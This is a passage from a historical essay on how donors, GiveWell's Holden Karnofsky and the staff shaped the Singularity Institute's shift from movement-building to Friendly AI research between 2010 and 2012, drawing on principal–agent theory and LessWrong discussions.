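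Power of this kind does not always give the supplier control. Pfeffer and Salancik listed further conditions, including that the organisation knows what the supplier wants and is able to comply, and that the supplier can see whether it has complied. The accounts record Thiel's donations but not what he asked for. If he had asked for progress on Friendly AI, he would have had trouble telling whether the institute was making any.

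Managers can reduce their dependence on a donor by finding other sources of money. They can also give the donor a role in the organization, which Pfeffer and Salancik call co-optation. A donor with a seat on the board is likely to stay loyal, but also gains a say in decisions. The institute did this repeatedly. Thiel joined its board of advisers on 13 February 2006, six days before the end of his matching drive. By spring 2011, according to a comment on Reinhart's article, three of the five directors were major recent donors, and the other two were Vassar and Yudkowsky. With a majority of the votes, donors had little need to threaten to stop giving. The board had changed a good deal since the theft, and its members could now inspect the bank accounts whenever they wished.

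One reader of Reinhart's article wanted the institute to publish its reasoning on disputed questions, including how suddenly AI might improve, before he donated "really substantial amounts". Karnofsky was waiting for impressive achievements. A matching drive discourages such waiting because a donor who holds out for better evidence past the deadline loses the match. It brings in money sooner but reduces donors' leverage.

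### Rewarding what donors can see

Donors can also shift a charity's work without intending to. The standard explanation comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which examines how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some of them can be measured. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers would spend more time on what the tests cover and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss.

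In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks and finds extra effort costly. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a reward for each unit of measured output. Luck affects the measurement, and the worker dislikes risk. With one task that the employer can measure and one that it cannot, the best reward for the measured task is, in simplified notation:

α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²D)

α is the reward per unit. B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the same for unmeasured work. k is how much unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. In the denominator, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement, and D is how steeply the worker's burden rises with extra measured work, after allowing for the unmeasured work given up.

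Suppose an extra hour of research is worth twice as much as an extra hour on a conference, and each extra hour on the conference takes half an hour from research. Then B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and k is a half, so the top line is zero. The employer should offer no reward for a successful conference, even though conferences are useful and easy to measure. If research were worth more than twice as much, the best reward would be negative.

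A flat wage works only if the worker will do some of the unmeasured task without being rewarded for it. That is doubtful in many jobs, but it is a fair assumption for the institute's staff, most of whom believed that the future of humanity depended on their research.

The institute's donors each responded to what they could see. Together they rewarded visible work, although, unlike an employer, they had never decided on a reward. Reinhart, who was careful and meant well, is an example. He could judge the Summit by its attendance, press coverage and income, and he praised it as "a particular success". He had no such figures for the research, and he asked how donors could verify its value in future years. He advised the institute to report more often on what Yudkowsky and the research fellows were doing, because supporters who can see the work are more likely to keep paying for it.

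The staff had a financial reason to care about appearances. Louie Helm, who worked on fundraising, urged readers of the same article to give through a public Facebook page, although it charged 4.75 per cent in fees. The page had stalled just short of $10,000, behind a charity for Romanian animals. Helm thought a higher total would make the institute look more respectable and bring in more donors.

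Academic papers are the part of research that donors can most easily see. The institute held another matching drive in December 2010, for $125,000, with Tallinn and Evans matching donations. A former visiting fellow who signed himself Kaj recommended the drive on LessWrong because the institute was "finally starting to get its paper-writing machinery into gear". Rewarding papers is better than rewarding conference attendance, but it still favours projects that one person can finish and a journal will print over slower work on the theory, some of which Yudkowsky thought too dangerous to publish.

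A donor who can judge the work for himself is less likely to distort it. According to the staff, Tallinn spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and gave money after failing to find one. He gave because the argument held up, and a donor can test an argument without counting outputs. But he had tested the case for worrying about AI, which could be sound even if the institute was making no progress on the solution.

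### Anticipating what donors want

Managers who want to keep a donor will try to guess what would please him, and may change their plans before he has said anything. If they guess correctly, he has no reason to complain, and to anyone who later reads the correspondence, the charity will seem to have decided on its own.

Managers may also misjudge what donors want. Pfeffer and Salancik stressed that an organisation responds to its surroundings as its managers perceive them, so a demand that a director only imagines can still change a budget. Muehlhauser's remark in 2012 that supporters were anxious for a shift to research is good evidence of what he believed, but weaker evidence of what they wanted.

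The institute's appeals for money suggest that its leaders had long expected donors to prefer research. Yudkowsky (2001) told the first donors that the long-term purpose was to build the seed AI. In 2007 the institute sought $400,000 in another drive with Thiel's backing, and Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) repeated its description of the purpose as a "long-term research program". Reinhart lists a Summit, a blog, a series of interviews and a video among the institute's activities that year, but leaves out Goertzel's appointment as director of research. Even so, the institute had asked for money for research, and many of the results were publicity.

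The leaders may simply have described the work they most hoped to do, and found that it cost more and took longer than a video. We can't tell from the appeals whether this is what happened, because they would read the same either way.

The institute also helped to form the donor expectations that it then had to meet, because many small donors had learned on LessWrong how to compare charities and why AI was dangerous. A donor who had read several hundred essays by Yudkowsky on not fooling oneself was likely to ask eventually what the research had produced.

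### The 2010 Singularity Research Challenge

One early fundraiser let donors show what they wanted by choosing where their money went. MIRI published *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* on 23 December 2009, a few weeks after Willey discovered the theft. Edwin Evans, Rolf Nelson, Henrik Jonsson, Jason Joachim and Robert Lecnik had put up $100,000 to match gifts made by 28 February. If other donors gave as much, the institute would have $200,000 for its work in 2010.

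The institute also published a list of grant proposals, many of them for academic papers, so that supporters could "easily fund the proposals you support most", according to the announcement reprinted in Discover's *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*. Donors who gave at least $1,000 could ask Salamon about a new topic. *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), a post on a blog about reducing suffering, encouraged utilitarians to take up the offer and suggested a study of which computations count as suffering.

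The drive reached its target on the last day. Of the $100,000, $78,455 went to the general fund, according to the final tally in *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge*, a LessWrong thread. That leaves $21,545, a little over a fifth, for named proposals. Donors specifically funded only two papers. A researcher at the institute later said that most people had not been interested in paying for particular projects.

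Donors saw a list of papers, but most of their money went to a fund that would also support the core staff, the Summit and the Visiting Fellows. At first sight, this counts against the idea that donors wanted research.

However, the fundraiser was called a Research Challenge, so someone who gave to the general fund may have thought they were paying for research. The institute encouraged this belief. MIRI's *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010) thanked donors and assured them that every donation "funds research and advocacy". Other donors may have trusted the staff to choose between papers better than they could themselves. Donors familiar with economics, as many on LessWrong were, might also have left small gifts unrestricted because they saw that the institute could offset a restriction by moving other money.

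The list was also a poor test of whether donors wanted object-level research. Its proposals included papers on containing a superintelligence, on collective action problems in AI risk and on philanthropy aimed at that risk, and a set of answers to common questions. A paper on whether human goals are coherent was closer to the theory of Friendly AI. A donor who wanted Yudkowsky to return to that theory full time might well have found nothing on the list to fund.

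The Challenge shows that few donors cared enough about particular papers to insist on them. Supporters were therefore not forcing the institute towards research through restricted gifts, at least at the beginning of 2010. The Challenge does not show whether they expected research in return for general gifts, since nobody asked them. The institute would have learned more by offering two funds, one for the theory of Friendly AI and one for outreach, and seeing which filled faster.

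Many of the papers came late, whether or not a donor had paid for them. By about the middle of 2011, the paper on human goals had appeared at a conference. The paper on containing a superintelligence had been accepted by a conference that was then cancelled, and its authors were looking for somewhere else to publish it. An outside author had agreed to write about philanthropy but never delivered, and his replacement had not finished. The researcher who reviewed the list admitted that the institute had badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to make progress on such papers, through the Visiting Fellows programme or otherwise. The system the institute had promised donors for reporting on the projects had also largely failed.

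Some of the delays were bad luck, but one arose because the two kinds of work competed for the same people. Muehlhauser and Salamon were responsible for new web pages introducing the subject, and these were delayed because the rationality camps also needed their time. Additional restricted donations would not have given either of them more time. The money might have paid for someone else, if the institute could have found a person able to write the papers, but the researcher's account suggests that finding such a person was harder than paying for one.

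Donations fell by about $92,000 from 2010 to 2011, after the papers were not ready on time. This doesn't show that donors were reacting to the delay, because a single large donor could have caused the fall by giving less or by sending a cheque in a different month.

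## 2011 to 2012: GiveWell asks for evidence of results

Donors to the 2010 Research Challenge mostly let the institute decide how to spend their money. Over the next two years, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell asked questions that few of those donors had asked. He interviewed the staff in February 2011 and was unsure afterwards whether they were the right team. In May 2012 he published a long critique advising people not to donate to the institute.

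### An evaluator with the same readers

GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded and helped run, studies charities and tells donors which ones to support. At first it kept to fields such as international aid, where a charity can repeat something that has worked before. The Singularity Institute was outside those fields, but Karnofsky looked into it because his readers kept asking about it.

Some of those readers were potential donors to the institute. People learned on LessWrong to compare charities, and they could use GiveWell's comparisons. In a discussion titled *I was wondering—what fraction of people here agree with Holden’s advice*, one participant said he had made his most recent donation to a malaria charity on GiveWell's recommendation, because the payoff was so much clearer. Karnofsky posted his 2012 critique only on LessWrong because he believed everyone who would be interested would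 see it there.

His doubts went back to the summer of 2010. In comments on the GiveWell blog, he accepted that a project with a real chance of preventing human extinction would deserve a lot of money, but he was not convinced that any existing project had such a chance. It bothered him that the arguments he heard would have sounded equally good for any proposal, whoever was carrying it out. He preferred projects that expected tangible results fairly soon, because their organisers could then be proved wrong.

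Applied crudely, that preference would have favoured the Summit over work on the theory of Friendly AI. The following February, the staff learned that Karnofsky wanted something more demanding.

### The February 2011 interview

Jasen Murray, who ran the Visiting Fellows programme, answered most of the questions. He said Michael Vassar, the president, was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognised experts who would make sense of the research on popular but confusing subjects such as diet. Yudkowsky was writing his books on rationality, and would go to Google's 2011 conference on general AI to make contacts for a future Friendly AI team. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were looking for academic outlets for the group's ideas. Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk had been surveying the literature on general AI and were preparing demonstrations for the same conference.

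That left the fellows, who were working on the theory itself, including a new account of rational choice called updateless decision theory. Their programme was due to end in March, and a "Rationality Bootcamp" replaced it in June.

The staff sorted all this into theory, publishing for prestige, "evangelism", and Vassar's interest in problems beyond AI. By evangelism they meant getting more people interested, and so "laying the groundwork for building an FAI team in the future". They thought the project could cost several million dollars a year once they had laid the groundwork and found the right people. They did not say how many people they would need, or how anyone would know the groundwork was finished. They had no immediate plans for more funding.

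Karnofsky took this to mean that the institute was not asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors. He still wanted to know whether to tell existing donors that it was, in stock-market terms, a "hold", which they should keep supporting, or a "sell", which nobody should support.

Karnofsky raised two obstacles. The first was a lack of endorsements. Many impressive people had spoken at the Summit, but few had said they agreed with the mission or thought this group could carry it out. The staff named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, and added that a friend of the community had joined Google's general-AI team. Karnofsky had not known about Tallinn, and said that talking with Tallinn might help change his mind.

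Second, he wanted to see an achievement that many people had attempted and few had managed, such as a patent, a commercially successful invention or a technical publication. He didn't think that making Friendly AI required any of these, but he reasoned that people with rare insight should be able to produce one, and that trying would make them accountable to something other than their own intuitions.

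The staff accepted most of this. They were trying to publish in traditional journals, and the Persistent Problems Group would be another way to show their competence. They said they had little to show because they had changed direction so often. Flare, the abandoned programming language, might have been impressive if Yudkowsky had not decided it was the wrong problem to work on.

The Singularity Institute was less willing to sell inventions, because knowledge that helps people build general AI could also help them build a dangerous one. Karnofsky suggested products that seemed harmless, such as speech recognition and translation software. Translation research proved riskier than it looked, since in 2017 researchers working on it produced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. But in 2011 a donor could not have known whether the institute's caution was sincere or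 an excuse.

Louie Helm, who became the institute's director of development that September, later said that calling the conversation an interview with the institute was "a complete lie". He said Karnofsky had picked a man who ran a student summer programme and knew nothing about the organisation's funding needs, and compared this to interviewing a random boy scout and then complaining about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. Muehlhauser agreed, more mildly, that Murray's answers had not represented the institute well.

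Karnofsky replied that he had asked Vassar for someone appropriate to meet, that Vassar had sent him to Murray, and that Vassar and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had both corrected the notes afterwards. Helm thanked him and admitted that he had not known this. So Vassar, the president, and Willey had both seen the statement that there were no immediate plans for more money, and it stayed in. Murray may well have been the wrong person to ask, but the institute had no written strategy until August, and others there may not have had a better answer.

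### The donor who wanted tools

Karnofsky spoke to Tallinn by phone on 10 May 2011. In the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn said he knew little about the institute's research output. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place. He also valued the Summit as a place to spread the ideas.

Karnofsky then asked Tallinn whether he would rather see work on raising awareness or on tools to address the problem. "Clearly tools are more valuable than awareness", Tallinn replied. One example was a hidden tripwire that would shut an AI down if it began to misbehave. Karnofsky pointed out that this left open whether the existing team could build such tools or should stick to awareness. Tallinn said he would like to see them try, and that with more money the obvious step was to expand the search for answers. He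 said they seemed to have enough money for what they were already doing.

This is some of the clearest evidence from the period of what a large donor wanted. Tallinn publicly said he preferred object-level research over a year before Muehlhauser wrote that supporters were anxious for it. Yet he had already given money to an organisation that spent most of its time on other things, and nothing in the transcript suggests he would stop. He thought there was more than a one in ten chance that AI would kill everyone, and compared the work to a terminally ill person's search for a cure, which such a person would fund even if it was unlikely to succeed.

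Karnofsky doubted that anybody could usefully begin the institute's work yet, and compared it to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and suspected that the framework of friendly and unfriendly AI might not apply to what actually happened. If they were right, moving money from conferences to theory would not have helped. A patent would not have settled Karnofsky's disagreement with Tallinn. According to *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, Karnofsky thought they disagreed mostly about philosophy and how people behave, and much less about computer science.

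### Karnofsky's advice to donors

Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on 11 May 2012. His main technical objection was that the institute neglected "tool AI", software that works out the best action and displays it without carrying it out. He thought this was safer than an AI that acts for itself. His other objections concerned the organisation. He said he had to judge its general competence because it had no proven activity to repeat.

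Karnofsky's view of the endorsements had not changed since 2011. People had pointed him to Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he thought, based on their Summit talks, that both disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect transparency and strong institutions to provide safety. Karnofsky suggested that they might be supporting the institute because of the Summit. If so, the Summit had brought in money from people who did not share the mission, and their endorsements were poor evidence for it.

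He also complained that the institute avoided "feedback loops", or regular ways of finding out from the world whether it was doing well. He welcomed the strategic plan and monthly updates it had begun to publish, but the goals in them were either basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. He saw no admission that its achievements so far had fallen short.

Karnofsky's most relevant criticism for the choice between research and movement-building was that the institute's activities did not match its goals. It wanted to build Friendly AI, or to develop theory for whoever did, but its core staff seemed to spend their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books. The one justification he could see was that better reasoning might lead more people to support the mission over time. But this depended on the institute's members being unusually good at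 reasoning, and nobody was testing whether they were. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but thought they proved no more about their author's rationality than good essays on basketball would prove about his jump shot.

This objection is stronger than one based on the number of papers. A movement that recruits people by teaching them to think will spread its founders' mistakes if the founders think badly, and its growth will look like success whether they think well or badly.

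The 2009 theft bothered him too. He thought such a large loss pointed to a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and he had found no satisfactory public explanation.

Karnofsky rejected the argument that the stakes were high enough to justify giving even if the chance of success was tiny. He called this Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that the victim hands over money for a tiny chance of getting it. The institute's staff told him in 2011 that they also rejected the argument, but Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met relied on it. Donors who give for that reason have no need to ask for results, because hardly any disappointing result could lower the chance of success enough to change their decision.

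He advised donors to withhold money. Those who wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction could put it into a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend grants to charities later, and label the account for that purpose. He thought the incentive this created would, by itself, probably do more for the institute's mission than a donation. Donors who each quietly stop giving have little influence, but if they visibly set the money aside, an organisation can see how much it could earn by improving.

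Karnofsky also said what would change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of public replies, provided that the executive director or a majority of the board approved them. More impressive achievements or endorsements would count, and so would clear statements from Thiel and Kurzweil that they agreed about Friendliness theory. If new arguments persuaded him, he would probably try to raise money for the institute himself. (He eventually led a foundation that gave it some.)

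### Muehlhauser's concessions

Muehlhauser had read a draft, and told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, or incorrect for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. That summer Muehlhauser published *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He approved it as an official response, along with a long comment on recent reforms and an essay by Yudkowsky on tool AI. The three pieces came to 13,940 words.

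| Criticism | What Muehlhauser conceded | What he said in defence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments | They were often vague | Clear writing takes time and money, and he had produced several introductions already |
| Few endorsements | Generally true | The institute had not tried very hard, and the leading AI textbook discussed Yudkowsky's work |
| No feedback loops | The institute should test itself wherever it could | Commercial products would distract it, and nobody can quickly check a forecast about the next 30 years |
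| Unproven rationality | Staff had often overestimated their own, himself included | Success in life is only a weak sign of rationality |
| Activities that did not match the goals | It had mostly done movement-building | Until very recently it lacked the money and the people for a research team |
| The theft | Karnofsky was right to be concerned | Courts had ordered the return of much of the money |

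In his comment on the reforms, he wrote that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate, because he could see the organisation from the inside "and it wasn't pretty". By the time he wrote the comment, he felt able to ask people for donations.

He called the question about activities "pretty easy to answer". He said a Friendly AI team needed at least a few million dollars a year and enough people who cared about AI risk that some would be outstanding mathematicians. He saw LessWrong, the Harry Potter novel and the Summit as the way to get both.

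That plan is coherent, but it seems to conflict with what donors had heard a year earlier, that the staff had no immediate plans for more money. Both could be true, since another $100,000 might have been of little use in 2011 even though $3 million would have paid for a team. In that case, a donor with $1,000 should care mainly about whether total donations will ever reach the millions. If they won't, the gift pays for more movement-building, which Karnofsky had complained about.

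Muehlhauser also compared the institute with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, a research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that also worked on AI risk. The Oxford group had more publications and prestige. The Singularity Institute was freer to do odd things, and he gave three examples of what it could do better than the Oxford group: a scholarly wiki on AI risk, unusual kinds of outreach to young mathematicians, and a series by Yudkowsky on the open problems in Friendly AI. Only the series was clearly object-level research, and Yudkowsky had not started writing it.

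In the comments, Karnofsky accepted that some of his criticisms lost force if the institute's mission was broad, but he thought a broad mission raised the standard of proof. Donors can check whether an organisation working on one narrow theoretical problem has delivered what it promised. They have much less to check when an organisation hopes to reduce AI risk in general and is building a community for now, so they need more confidence in the team. Wei Dai asked him to describe an organisation that would meet his standard, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within five or ten years if donors saved their money as he advised. This was a fair question, because saving the money only helps if there is eventually something better to spend it on.

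Muehlhauser warned that the charity administering a donor-advised fund could ignore the donor's wishes. Karnofsky doubted that the large investment firms offering such accounts would do so, and Muehlhauser agreed after looking into it.

### Whether movement-building is progress

One reader asked Muehlhauser how to know that a donation would not end up "merely funding a bunch of movement-building leading to no real progress". The reader thought the AI problem was hard, and that people stuck on a hard problem naturally settle for supporting work.

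Another reader answered that movement-building counts more directly as progress for the Singularity Institute than for Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, because much of the institute's mission is to persuade people not to do something very dangerous. Oxfam could convince a million people that famine is terrible without feeding anyone, but the institute may have done its job if it persuades the one team about to build an unsafe AI not to.

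The first reader thought this a good point, but saw no evidence that anyone likely to create an AI soon had now decided against it. Someone mentioned Moshe Looks, who had come to support the institute and was said to head Google's general-AI team, but added that Google did not really have such a team. A third participant thought established researchers were the wrong people to look at, because the institute was more likely to reach students who would otherwise have gone into AI and steer them towards something safer. He suspected that there were quite a few such students, but could not name any.

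A list of people who had changed their work, showing what they had planned before and what they did instead, would be better evidence of the movement's results than attendance, web traffic or the number of donors. Those figures would rise whether or not the movement was achieving anything. The list would have to include people whose changes went against the institute's aims. In 2011 the staff had cited a friend's job on Google's general-AI team as a sign of outside approval. If the institute exists to stop people building dangerous AI, that job could be good news (a careful person on the inside) or bad news (one more talented person speeding up the work). Somebody would need to follow his career to find out which.

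Muehlhauser instead defended movement-building as preparation for research, a claim that is easier to test. The institute could say in advance how much money and how many candidates it needed, then see whether research began once it had them or whether the requirement grew. The figure of "a few million dollars a year" was a first step towards stating that requirement.

He agreed with the worried reader that outreach was not enough, and said he had been lobbying for the series on open problems since the institute hired him. Yudkowsky planned to begin the series in mid-August.

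### How much to tell supporters

Another comment under the reply described two models of what happens when a charity explains itself in detail. In the first, supporters learn why the work matters and how the charity turns money into something they value, so they expect each dollar to achieve more and they give more.

In the second, most supporters give because they feel warmly towards the organisation, and that warmth hardly grows once they understand the mission well enough to donate. Every further statement gives them something else to disagree with, and even small disagreements add up to reduce their support. A newsletter that repeats the same few points will therefore raise more money than a long and honest essay. The commenter feared that this was closer to the truth.

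The theft gave some support to the second model. The board had expected donors to punish the institute for reporting the theft but reported it anyway, partly because it felt it owed them honesty. Three years later, the theft was still damaging goodwill towards the institute. When one LessWrong reader described it to a friend who was studying accounting, the friend immediately said he would never give to an organisation without audited accounts. Muehlhauser replied that the institute could not yet afford an audit but would honour any gift restricted to paying for one.

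Karnofsky's reaction to the draft supports the first model, because an admission of fault raised his opinion of the institute. But he was a sceptic deciding whether to start giving, while the second model describes existing donors. The reactions collected in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* were similarly mixed. One reader had often heard on LessWrong that the institute was a good place to donate, and found the critique very persuasive. Others said it only summarised what regular readers had thought for years.

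The reply also divided readers. One was grateful for what he called the only substantial public statement the institute had made on LessWrong. Another showed it to a chat channel of sceptics, one of whom summed it up as "yes we are bad but we will improve". After reading Muehlhauser's remark that it was too early to commit to one approach to Friendly AI, a third found it unsettling that an organisation more than ten years old was still at an early stage.

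One commenter pointed out that the institute was not free to choose whichever model raised more money, because it wanted to make the public more rational and could hardly do that while relying on donors not to think too hard. Saying less would also have left it with the donors least inclined to ask what the research had produced. The institute already received little outside feedback on how it was doing, and would then have received even less.

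## August 2011 to December 2012: the strategic plan, impatient donors and the turn to research

In August 2011, three months before Muehlhauser became executive director, the Singularity Institute's staff finished a plan to bring its activities closer to its goals. The institute already had this plan when Karnofsky complained in May 2012 that the two did not match. By December 2012 it was telling donors that it had done enough movement-building and would now put much more of their money into research. Between August 2011 and December 2012, Muehlhauser wrote that supporters were impatient for this change and that he wanted it too.

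### Twenty goals

The Singularity Institute adopted three strategies with 20 goals between them: four for solving research problems, nine for gathering people and money, and seven for improving the organisation. These counts are a crude measure of priorities, since solving the open problems of Friendly AI theory and redesigning a website each count as one goal. But the research goals were also the least worked out. The planners knew from years of running a community what it needed, but nobody knew how to make an AI friendly. They listed five concrete steps for LessWrong, including writing materials to make local meetups more fun, and none for solving the problems of Friendly AI theory.

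They also chose four priorities for 2011 and 2012. The first was "public-facing research", which meant published work. Outreach and fundraising came next, then better management, then the Summit. The list did not include theoretical work that was not meant for publication.

If donations stayed level, the institute planned to let the Summit grow on its own income, have Yudkowsky finish his books and return to Friendly AI, invite four to eight more research associates, redesign the website and expand the volunteer programme. If donations rose by $500,000 a year and stayed there, it would hire the two extra researchers and run the summer programme, a two-week course for students who had excelled in mathematics and computing contests. It would also offer large cash prizes for solving important problems, host professors on sabbatical and hold workshops.

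Nearly everything on the second list was research or a way of finding researchers. In effect, the planners were offering donors movement-building at the current level of giving, and a research group as well if they gave more. An extra $500,000 would have required donations to rise about three-quarters above their 2011 level. Without that increase, supporters who wanted more research had to hope the institute would drop other work.

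The planners saw an opportunity to hand rationality training to another organisation so that the institute could "focus on Friendly AI research". The institute had therefore written down the idea of turning to research nearly a year before Muehlhauser described supporters as anxious for it.

### What the first readers wanted

After the Singularity Institute (2011) announced the plan on LessWrong, a reader who had given $500 in January gave another $500. The reader had not been thinking of giving again, especially after the disappointing GiveWell interviews, but the plan changed their mind. Its attractions were greater transparency, greater efficiency and contact with other organisations, not research.

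Another reader approved of moving the rationality training out, and thought donors expected their money to go to "AI research and related issues, including the summits". The summits were conferences and count as movement-building by almost any definition, but this reader grouped them with the research because both were about AI. If many donors thought the same way, they wanted the institute to concentrate on AI, and a conference about AI would have satisfied them as much as technical research would.

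A third reader asked why the institute would part with the training but keep the Summit, since without an explanation people might suspect that some of the staff opposed only the training. A member of staff replied that the institute might part with the Summit too at some point, but that parting with the training was more urgent. Another reader suggested that rationality courses might one day support themselves in every large city, which would be wonderful, but that they could take over the institute's attention long before then.

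The reader who had asked about the Summit also doubted that large prizes would work, guessing that a good problem attracts clever people more than cash does. The reader recalled that another LessWrong member had got very good answers by posting questions to communities like MathOverflow, a website for mathematicians, and had found that most of the effort went into stating the problems precisely. That work, the reader said, did not need to wait for another $500,000. The staff member agreed, and was already working with Yudkowsky and others on a list of open problems, which would cover the large part of the research that could safely be done in public.

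By December 2011 some readers had become less patient. A commenter called bryjnar, discussing Muehlhauser's video answers to LessWrong's questions, asked where the progress was if the institute was so focused on solving hard problems in mathematics and computer science. The worry, bryjnar wrote, was that people saw the institute as a place for endless talk about the problem. Muehlhauser did not dispute this. He said that he talked "almost non-stop" to his colleagues about publishing their research, and that he was fitting in papers of his own around the Summit and his new job. He thought only one of the papers he named, on open problems, could be significant research progress. The others would set out the basics, because he thought it was hard to advance a subject before someone had clearly written these down.

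He also posted an e-mail from a first-year mathematics student who had cared about the survival of humanity since the age of twelve and wanted to work on Friendly AI theory. It was one of several he received after asking possible collaborators to write to him. These e-mails came at about the same time as readers were asking for research.

### The review of July 2012

The plan set no dates for its goals, but Muehlhauser remembered hoping to reach most of them by the end of 2012. In July he reported on LessWrong what had happened to each of the 20. He did not grade them all, but his answers fall roughly into the following groups.

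| Kind of goal | Done | Partly done | Not done, or barely begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research (4) | None | Clarify the open problems; recruit researchers | Solve problems in Friendly AI theory; estimate the current risk from AI |
| Growth (9) | Run the Summit; cultivate LessWrong; publish academic work; befriend sympathetic communities; expand volunteering; improve the website; keep in touch with donors | None | Apply for grants; reach the public through the media and Yudkowsky's books |
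| Organisation (7) | Start a separate rationality organisation; secure lines of credit; earn more on savings; advertise jobs | Become more transparent; prepare orientation for new staff; set standards for staff | None |

The institute had met seven of its nine growth goals and none of its four research goals. Muehlhauser said that solving problems in the theory was a long-term aim, and that he had never intended to be doing it by the end of 2012. His best news was that Vladimir Slepnev, a research associate, was making interesting progress in decision theory and writing a paper about it. He regretted how little the institute had done to estimate the risk, and wished it had the money to hire someone for that work.

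Recruitment had gone better. The institute had added half a dozen research associates and nearly a dozen remote researchers, a few of them full-time. It had not toured universities or mathematics competitions, because Muehlhauser did not think the tours were worth doing with the institute's current funds.

The number of research goals the institute met depends on how its academic papers are classified. The planners had counted them as a way of gathering support. Muehlhauser reported that the institute would have more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined, though he conceded in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) that some had been delayed until 2013. If the papers count as research, the institute met one of its five research goals. Most of them, however, summarised the case for worrying about AI or answered objections to it, and a supporter who wanted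 a theory of Friendly AI would not yet have had one.

Growth goals are also easier to complete on schedule than research goals. A manager can promise a new website by the spring and probably deliver it, but cannot promise a theorem by then. Even if the institute had put equal effort into both kinds of work, it would have completed more of its growth goals. The table is therefore weak evidence of effort, but better evidence of what donors could see: a well-attended conference, a tidier website and a research programme still in preparation.

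That same month the institute cited its record in an appeal for money. MIRI (2012), then still called the Singularity Institute, told donors that it had achieved most of the plan's near-term goals, which was just about true, at 11 out of 20. Its first example was that "We outlined the open research problems related to our work", but in his review Muehlhauser claimed only that it had done this "to some degree". The proper outline was to be Yudkowsky's series of posts on open problems, which he told readers to expect in late August. In late September a reader asked whether anybody was still working on it.

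Muehlhauser's overall verdict was that the institute was a bit behind, mainly because it had poured so much into launching CFAR.

### The support base and its expectations

He ended his review with fundraising, which he wrote had been "a challenge". One donor had failed to pay a pledge of $46,000 despite repeated reminders. The pledge equalled about 7 per cent of the institute's donations in 2011, or more than half of Yudkowsky's annual salary. He also wrote that supporters were "understandably" anxious to see a shift from movement-building to research on Friendly AI, "a shift I have been fighting for since I was made Executive Director".

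Muehlhauser did not claim that the donor kept the $46,000 because the research had not appeared, though the two halves of the sentence could be read that way. People also fail to honour pledges because their business does badly or because they never quite meant them.

His other complaint was that repairing the institute took time and sometimes money but did not attract donations, because donors found it unexciting. Some of the repairs were very basic. Until September 2011 the institute had no working donor database, hardly tracked what its projects cost, and ignored its accountant's recommendations. Muehlhauser had found most of the remedies in a beginner's guide to running non-profits. When he became director and called the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

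In May 2012, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had disagreed in public about whether donors deserved any credit for the institute's improvements. Yudkowsky wrote that the improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser replied that most had cost very little, and that the institute had lacked "general rationality" more than money. Yudkowsky then explained that he meant donations had kept the institute running long enough to take a chance on Muehlhauser. He said he had known that he could not run it himself, and the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. If that is right, the donors who gave without insisting on results paid for the period in which the institute learned how to produce them, as well as for the years in which it did not learn. Nobody giving in 2009 could have known whether it would.

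Muehlhauser thought reform bored donors, but at least one reader gave $500 because the plan promised transparency and efficiency. The gift was small, though, and lines of credit are hard to make interesting in a fundraising letter.

One reader of the July review quoted the sentence about anxious supporters and asked how Muehlhauser was dividing the two kinds of work, and where the Summit and papers like the two the institute had written for an academic volume on the singularity belonged. The reader worried that the institute might become less effective if it moved away from movement-building, since all its big successes so far seemed to be things one could call by that name. The reader also worried that if a substantial number of donors were giving mainly in the hope that the institute would build a Friendly AI fairly soon, it might have to "appease donors with unrealistic expectations".

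The table of goals supports the first worry. An organisation takes a risk when it switches from work it does well to work it hasn't yet proved it can do, even if the new work matters more. The usual reply is that movement-building succeeds by making the research possible, so the institute would have wasted that success if it had never started the research. That reply depends on whether the movement had produced researchers yet, which is only partly clear from the review.

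Two people replied to the second worry. The first, a donor, expected the institute to do "the right thing, whatever that may be" to bring about a good result from superhuman intelligence, and didn't want to dictate how because the staff were the experts. The second thought some object-level research was necessary to keep the rest of the work grounded, but that movement-building was "very important right now" because the institute had to recruit more researchers and raise the money to pay them. This supporter considered the planned series on open problems a good example of movement-building with real content, and had no fixed idea of how long the whole problem would take.

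Neither was pressing for a Friendly AI by any particular date or asking the institute to give up recruiting. The first would apparently have kept giving whichever direction Muehlhauser chose. The commenter who showed the most disappointment in the discussion had expected much more progress on Yudkowsky's rationality books. The institute had put them on hold and hired a best-selling science author to try working on them in the autumn. Another reader was delighted by this because it would take pressure off Yudkowsky. The books were part of movement-building, so at least one supporter was impatient for more of the work that the support base was said to be tired of.

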